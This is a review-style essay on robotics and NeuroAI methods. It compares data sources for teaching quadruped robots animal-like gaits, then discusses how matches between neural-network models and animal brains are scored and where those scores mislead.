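The public dog recordings that both Peng and colleagues and Kang and colleagues used come from a single animal, according to *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (2025). For *QuadFM* (2026), Gao, Yang and colleagues assembled a larger collection of about 20 hours. Half is motion capture of real dogs, and the rest comes from animators, people driving a robot by remote control, and AI-generated videos of dogs. To find out what each source contributes, the team trained a separate tracking controller on each one in simulation. The table shows the average position error of the robot's body parts.

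| Training clips | Hours | Error on the team's own test clips | Error on clips from an older dog dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog motion capture | 10.0 | 23.4 cm | 12.0 cm |
| Animators | 3.9 | 7.7 cm | 10.7 cm |
| Remote control | 4.7 | 8.1 cm | 13.0 cm |
| Generated video | 1.6 | 13.1 cm | 11.5 cm |
| All four | 20.3 | 7.4 cm | 10.2 cm |

The team's own test clips include dancing and greeting, while the dog recordings contain only basic gaits, so the first error column puts the dog recordings at a disadvantage. But the animators' clips also did better on the older dog dataset, with less than half as many hours. Variety probably matters more here than whether the movement came from a real animal. The test measures only how accurately a controller follows a clip, not how natural the result looks. Animators also know how dogs move from watching them.

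Ordinary video is far easier to collect than motion capture. In *CopyQuad*, Danesh, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained the ANYmal robot on one internet clip per skill: a dog walking, a horse walking, a horse trotting, a dog bowing and a dog giving its paw. A side view doesn't show how far the legs swing sideways. Other systems estimate this with a depth-estimation network, but Danesh and colleagues set it to the width of the robot's own stance because depth estimates can be unreliable. The distance between a dog's hips is fixed, but in one depth model's estimates it varied by 40% to 107% of its average.

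The real robot stayed up for the full 20 seconds in all ten trials of each gait. Its joint angles were 13 to 17 degrees off the target, compared with 28 to 30 degrees for a simulated robot that stands still, so it copied the pattern of each gait more than the exact poses. The error for the dog's walk was 14.3 degrees in simulation and 16.8 on the robot, so most of it was already present in simulation. Using video instead of motion capture of the same walk added 3 degrees of error in a simulated test with clean, computer-made video. The method doesn't suit a canter, in which a dog's paws swing about 11 centimetres from side to side, compared with less than 5 in a walk.

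Humanoid robots can use human recordings, which are much more plentiful than animal ones. These recordings may help four-legged robots too. *Two2Four* (2026), for example, converts human walking and running into quadruped motion. People can also demonstrate movements by remote control, which avoids the mismatch between human and robot bodies because the robot itself performs the recorded movement.

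### What the dog adds

The clearest benefit of animal data is a reward with fewer terms. In *Imitate and Repurpose* (Bohez, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues, 2022), ANYmal first learned from dog recordings, and then needed only one reward term, for matching the commanded velocity, to walk under joystick control. Han and colleagues needed two terms for most of their obstacles. They list five systems from about the same time that learned difficult obstacles or jumps without animal data, using rewards of 3 to 16 terms. Four of the five also needed a hand-designed progression from easy to hard training. But one of the five needed only three terms, plus a set of waypoints. Han and colleagues' count of two also leaves out the five reward terms that taught MAX to imitate the Labrador, and the work of recording the dog and retargeting its movements.

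The same comparison shows that dog recordings aren't necessary for agility, since robots without them climbed obstacles, crawled, and jumped over gaps. The list can't show which system is most agile, because the robots weigh between 11.5 and 55 kilograms and never ran the same course. The version of MAX that started without the dog's movements earned a reward at every step for facing the right way, but on the bars, hurdles and blocks it earned its speed reward only at the end of a successful run. It also had no easier tasks to start with, and both conditions make learning from scratch harder. So the recordings made a simple reward workable, but other teams reached similar skills with more elaborate training. *Generalized Animal Imitator* (2023) reports that a real robot ran, jumped and did backflips with one controller, but the controller learned from a mixture of animal and hand-designed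 movements.

Danesh and colleagues ran a more direct comparison in simulation by removing the imitation terms from the reward and leaving the rest of the training unchanged. The robot still walked at 0.27 metres a second, close to the 0.29 of the version that copied the dog, and it stayed up just as long. But it crouched, with its body 0.3 metres off the ground instead of 0.5. The comparison may exaggerate how much imitation improved posture, because the remaining reward, as printed in the paper, also includes the target height, and a crouch that deep would lose nearly half of that reward. More training or a better-tuned reward might have made the robot stand up without imitating the dog.

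Looking natural isn't always an advantage either. ANYmal's body swayed much more with the controller Bohez and colleagues trained on dog recordings than with a conventional one designed to keep it steady. The swaying is harmless for walking but a nuisance on a robot that carries a camera.

The claim about energy use is the weakest. Han and colleagues call their robot's movements energy-efficient, but they report only motor torques, and none from a controller trained without the dog data. Engineers can also reward low energy use directly. *Around the World* (2026) cites a 2022 paper by Fu, Kumar, Malik and Pathak, *Minimizing energy consumption leads to the emergence of gaits in legged robots*, whose title suggests that natural-looking gaits may not require an animal to copy. Researchers could test the claim by running both kinds of controller on the same robot, at the same speed over the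 same distance, and measuring how much battery charge each one uses.

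## How a match between a model and a brain is scored

Researchers cannot tell by looking whether a network works like a brain, so they rely on scores. They scored the simulated rat, the simulated zebrafish and the Mouse vs. AI entries in three different ways. Without a common standard, it is unclear how high a score has to be before a model counts as brain-like.

### The NeuroAI Turing Test

Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose a standard. A model should differ from an animal's brain no more than two animals' brains differ from each other, and it should also behave like the animal. They consider behaviour alone too weak a test, and the worm network that walked in a fly's body is a good example of why. To test the internal activity, researchers would do the following:

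1. Record the same brain area in several animals under the same conditions, and record the model's activity under those conditions too.
2. Choose a way to measure difference, such as regression or representational similarity analysis (RSA).
3. Measure the difference between every pair of animals, and between the model and every animal.
4. Compare the two sets of differences with a statistical test. The model passes if the test finds no significant gap and the model's differences are not systematically larger.

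Noise in the neurons' responses lowers every score, so Feather and colleagues correct for it:

corrected correlation = raw correlation / √(reliability of the prediction × reliability of the target)

Researchers estimate each reliability by splitting the repeated showings in half and checking how well the two halves agree. A network usually gives the same output every time, so predictions from it are reliable, but predictions from another animal's neurons are less reliable because those neurons are noisy too.

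Suppose researchers try to predict the activity of mouse B's neurons, first from a network and then from mouse A's neurons. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Predictor | Raw correlation | Raw R² | Reliability of prediction | Reliability of mouse B | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.63 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Mouse A | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

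The network predicts mouse B with a higher raw R² than mouse A does. The noise ceiling for R² is 0.81, so the network explains about half of the variance that any model could. After correcting for noise, mouse A scores 0.83 and the network only 0.70, so the network fails the test. Its raw score was higher only because noise in mouse A's data lowered mouse A's raw score. A full test would repeat this comparison for every pair of mice.

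The animal-to-animal score also helps researchers decide what to do next. If no model reaches it, the models need work. If models reach it and it is close to the noise ceiling, the dataset leaves little room to measure further improvement, and researchers need a harder one. If models reach it but it is low, either the data are poor or individuals really differ. If individuals differ, a good model may resemble an average animal more than any single one.

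Feather and colleagues report that models reach about 90% of the animal-to-animal score in mouse visual cortex and in a monkey brain area involved in object recognition, but fall far below that score in monkey dorsomedial frontal cortex. They conclude that some standard vision datasets leave models little room to improve their scores.

They also admit that the test can be too easy, because limited data make two animals look less alike than they are. A model also passes when the test finds no significant difference, so weak data make passing easier. With three animals, RSA gives three animal-to-animal differences and three model-to-animal ones. Even if all three of the model's differences are larger than all three between animals, a standard two-sided rank test gives a p-value of 0.1, which is not significant at the usual 0.05. No model could fail that part of the test with three animals,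 which is the number of rats the simulated rat study had per brain area. A stricter rule would require researchers to show that the model lies within a stated margin of the animals.

*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to 47 vision models and brain scans of ten people who watched more than 1,000 short videos. The best models matched or beat the person-to-person score in almost every visual area when scored with regression, but not when scored with RSA. Several very different models also tied for first place.

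To separate models with tied scores, researchers compared patterns of similarity across visual areas. Measuring how similar one person's primary visual cortex is to each visual area in another person gives a profile of high and low scores. A model layer that resembles primary visual cortex should have the same profile. The profiles were very stable from person to person, but even top-ranked models often failed to reproduce them.

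### Inter-animal transforms

Feather and colleagues let researchers choose the measure, and the choice matters a lot. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, suggest basing the choice on comparisons between animals. Aran Nayebi co-wrote both papers. Their inter-animal transform class is the strictest set of functions that maps one animal's neural responses onto another's as accurately as possible. Matching neurons one to one is too strict, because two mice don't have identical sets of neurons, but a very flexible function can make different brain areas look alike.

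The researchers first looked for the right mapping functions in a population of artificial networks that shared a design but started from different random values. Linear regression from a layer in one network to the same layer in another worked only moderately well. Each unit adds up its inputs and passes the sum through a curved function, much as a neuron turns its input into a firing rate. The sums were close to linearly related across networks, but the outputs were not. They therefore built a "zippering" transform that inverts this function, applies a linear fit and then reapplies the function. It predicted the other network better than linear regression did and was better at telling layers apart.

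An approximate version also beat plain regression in recordings from 31 mice. In human brain scans, regression did best, perhaps because scans are too coarse to show the effect of single neurons' curves.

Mapping in both directions changes the ranking of models the most. Researchers usually predict the brain from the model but not the model from the brain. Suppose the neurons in an area respond to orientation and colour. In one network, all the units respond to these features. In another, only half do, and the rest respond to features that no neuron in the area responds to. Both networks predict the neurons perfectly, so they tie. But the neurons can predict only half the units of the second network, so its average over the two directions is 0.75, compared with 1.0 for the first.

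Thobani and colleagues found such a case in human visual cortex. They compared ordinary networks with topographic ones, whose training encourages nearby units to respond alike, as neighbouring neurons do. The networks scored almost the same when the researchers used them to predict brain responses, but very differently when they used brain responses to predict the networks. In that second direction, topographic networks with a moderate layout constraint scored highest.

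A few hundred recorded neurons may fail to predict a good model's units only because the electrodes missed the relevant neurons. Thobani and colleagues acknowledge this sampling problem, and say that correcting for noise in the brain data used to make the predictions is still an open challenge with scans.

One study concludes that accuracy and the ability to tell systems apart go together, because a measure that is too strict can't match the same brain area in two animals. But *Measuring the Measures* (2025) reports that stricter measures separate families of artificial networks better. It assumes that networks from the same family should look alike, and acknowledges that this may not hold. The two studies define success differently, so they don't settle how strict a measure should be.

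### Tests with a known answer

Nobody knows the true model of a mouse's brain, so researchers can't check directly whether a score would pick it. They can instead test the usual method on a system whose workings they know and see whether it picks the right model.

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, used artificial networks in place of a brain. They recorded 3,000 units from a layer of one network, without noise, and used regression to try to identify the network's design from six candidates. The candidates included the correct design, trained from a different random start. Regression picked the right design for most layers but got several wrong. It matched layers of ResNet18, which has no feedback connections, to a network that has them. The same error with real recordings would lead a neuroscientist to conclude wrongly that a brain area uses feedback.

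Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which like RSA compares how two systems arrange the same stimuli, ranked the right design first each time. It was worse at telling whether the target was a convolutional network or a transformer, a type of network that combines information from all over an image. When the exact design was not among the candidates, CKA found no significant difference between the two families in 15 layers, and regression found none in 10.

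In one of their tests, regression from the network AlexNet predicted monkey neurons about as well as it predicted another copy of AlexNet. So a model could have exactly the right design and still score no higher than current models do.

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgements about which of three pictures is the odd one out. They used linear probing, which reweights and mixes a network's features to match the data. They then used each model in turn to generate artificial judgements, with enough noise to make them as variable as people's, and compared how well all 20 models predicted them.

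The model that had generated the data should have won, but with a few thousand judgements it won less than 20% of the time, where guessing would give 5%. With about 100,000 judgements it won less than half the time, and even with 4.2 million it won less than 80%. The mistakes were systematic, with one model often winning on data that others had generated, so more data would probably not remove them. Giving every model the same number of features didn't help either.

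Avitan and Golan found that without any fitting, the models were easier to tell apart but predicted people's judgements much worse. They tested behaviour, not neurons, and they say the size of the problem may differ for neural data. In real experiments, the true model is not among the candidates.

Flexible fitting has a large effect on brain data too. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* (2021) compared networks with human visual cortex and found that training a network on images raised the variance it explained by 57%, while fitting its features to the brain improved the match by a further 124%. Testing on held-out pictures doesn't show whether the regression has amplified a feature the network barely uses until it dominates the prediction.

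*Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain* describes a case in which the most predictive models did not match key properties of the circuit. Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, argue that high scores on a popular benchmark of monkey neurons are also a poor measure of how closely a model resembles the brain. Feather and colleagues take this objection to be that the scores depend too much on picture backgrounds. They reply that the monkey neurons respond to more than the object's category, so a good model should too.

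Avitan and Golan recommend choosing stimuli on which the candidate models disagree, restricting the fit, and building models that need less fitting. A simple precaution is to run a known-answer test with the same number of stimuli, neurons and candidates as the real experiment. If the method can't get the right answer in that test, it probably can't get it with the animal's data.

### A fish whose wiring is known

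The closest test to the embodied cases uses simZFish, the simulated zebrafish of Liu and colleagues. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) recorded 36 units of simZFish's circuit while the simulated fish watched moving stripes. A language model then wrote and improved hundreds of programs to predict the units' activity. The best program was almost ten times as accurate as standard forecasting methods on held-out data recorded with the same kinds of stripes.

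The winning program still got the circuit wrong. In simZFish, a group of neurons late in the pathway gets its input from earlier neurons, but in the program these late neurons mostly drove each other. The program also failed on a stripe pattern that was not in the training data. When the researchers specified which connections exist, but not how strong they are, the search found a program that recovered the right mix of excitation and inhibition. The error in its wiring was more than 30 times smaller, and it performed much better on the new stripes.

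With its visual input removed, the true circuit predicted the activity worse than a baseline that predicted no change, because the circuit falls silent without input while the real activity continues. A benchmark that leaves out what the animal senses can therefore score the true circuit below a trivial baseline.

Lueckmann and colleagues recommend giving models the sensory input, testing them on types of stimulus absent from their training data, and constraining them with wiring diagrams. Their test had no unobserved neurons or measurement noise, so real recordings will be harder to model.

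### Measures and conditions that change the winner

Alex Williams writes in The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* that researchers use well over 30 measures of similarity. Some are nearly the same, such as RSA and CKA, which become equivalent with a small adjustment. Others measure different things. A high regression score means that one system contains enough information to reconstruct the other, while a high RSA score means that both arrange the information in the same way. Williams recommends reporting several measures, which stops researchers from reporting only the most favorable one, though it wouldn't have resolved the disagreement that Höfling and colleagues found between regression and RSA.

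A model can score well on any of these measures without containing the information that the animal's task required. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) describes a method for adjusting artificial data until they score highly against recordings from monkeys, and the resulting data can lack this information. Researchers can check for this by trying to read the relevant variables directly from the model.

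The choice of conditions can matter more than the measure. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) tested speech models on vowels, whose known arrangement by sound provides a correct answer to compare against. Across 15 languages, trained models matched that arrangement better than simple sound features did, by an average of 0.0545. Changing which vowels were compared, while keeping the number the same, shifted this advantage by 0.146. Changing the number made almost no difference. These choices changed the ranking of languages but not the ranking of models.

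The simulated rat study depends on a similar choice, because its RSA compares types of behaviour that were sorted by software. Dividing walking from sniffing differently might change the scores, and repeating the analysis with several sortings would show by how much.

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) warns that standard CKA is unreliable when there are many more neurons or units than stimuli, which is common in neuroscience. With that many random features, all pairs of stimuli are about equally far apart in both systems, so the systems look alike. Two tables of random numbers, each with 100 stimuli and 1,000 units, would have a standard CKA score of about 0.91 out of 1. A corrected formula removes this bias, and shuffling the order of the stimuli in one system gives a quick estimate of the score expected by chance.

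### Drift, movement and laboratories

None of these known-answer tests includes slow drift, which is common in animal recordings. For example, an electrode may shift in the tissue, or a thirsty mouse may drink its fill and slow down. Any two quantities that drift slowly tend to look related, even when they are unrelated. If two series each change by an independent random step at every moment, a straight-line fit from one to the other explains about 24% of the variance on average.

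Careless splitting of the data can inflate the score. Suppose researchers cut a 20-minute session into 12,000 bins of 100 milliseconds and pick 80% of them at random for training. About 96% of the test bins then have a training bin right next to them. Slowly changing units in the model work like a clock, so the regression can score well just by learning how active a neuron was at each point in the session and repeating that for the test bins.

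Testing on a continuous block with a gap before it removes most of this leak, and testing on another day is better. Even a separate block can give a misleadingly high score if the neuron's activity and the model's both decline steadily through the session. To check for this, researchers can also score the neurons against the model's activity from a different session. That activity often has a similar slow trend but doesn't line up with the events of the recorded session, so a real match should score clearly higher.

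Movement and arousal can also inflate a score, even in the visual cortex. Suppose running and pupil size alone explain 30% of a neuron's variance, a network alone explains 35%, and both together explain 37%. The network adds only 7 percentage points, and the rest of its score could come from movement or arousal. Researchers should report both the 35% and the 7 points. Neurons in motor areas help control movement, so subtracting movement would remove much of the activity a model should explain. A better control in these areas is to compare the network's score with that of a single regression on all the movement measurements.

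Movement also complicates the NeuroAI Turing Test. Two mice that watch the same film run at different moments, so neither predicts the other's running-related activity, and their score is low. A model that receives the second mouse's running speed can beat that score without processing the film as a mouse does. For a fair comparison, the prediction from the first mouse should also use the second mouse's running speed. Researchers can compare freely moving rats only by type of behaviour.

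Differences between laboratories can lower the score a model needs to pass in the same way. Suppose two laboratories record three mice each. Mice from the same laboratory agree at 0.80, but mice from different laboratories agree at 0.60 because the screens, handling or probe positions differ. The average over all 15 pairs is 0.68. A model that scores 0.70 with every mouse passes, although it matches each mouse less well than the other mice from the same laboratory do. The recording method has a similar effect. Feather and colleagues cite a mouse study in which agreement between animals rose faster with the number of neurons for Neuropixels probes than for calcium imaging.

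Researchers can avoid this by calculating the animal-to-animal score within each laboratory, then leaving one laboratory out and checking whether the models keep their ranking. The International Brain Laboratory's map would suit this check because twelve laboratories recorded mice doing the same task.
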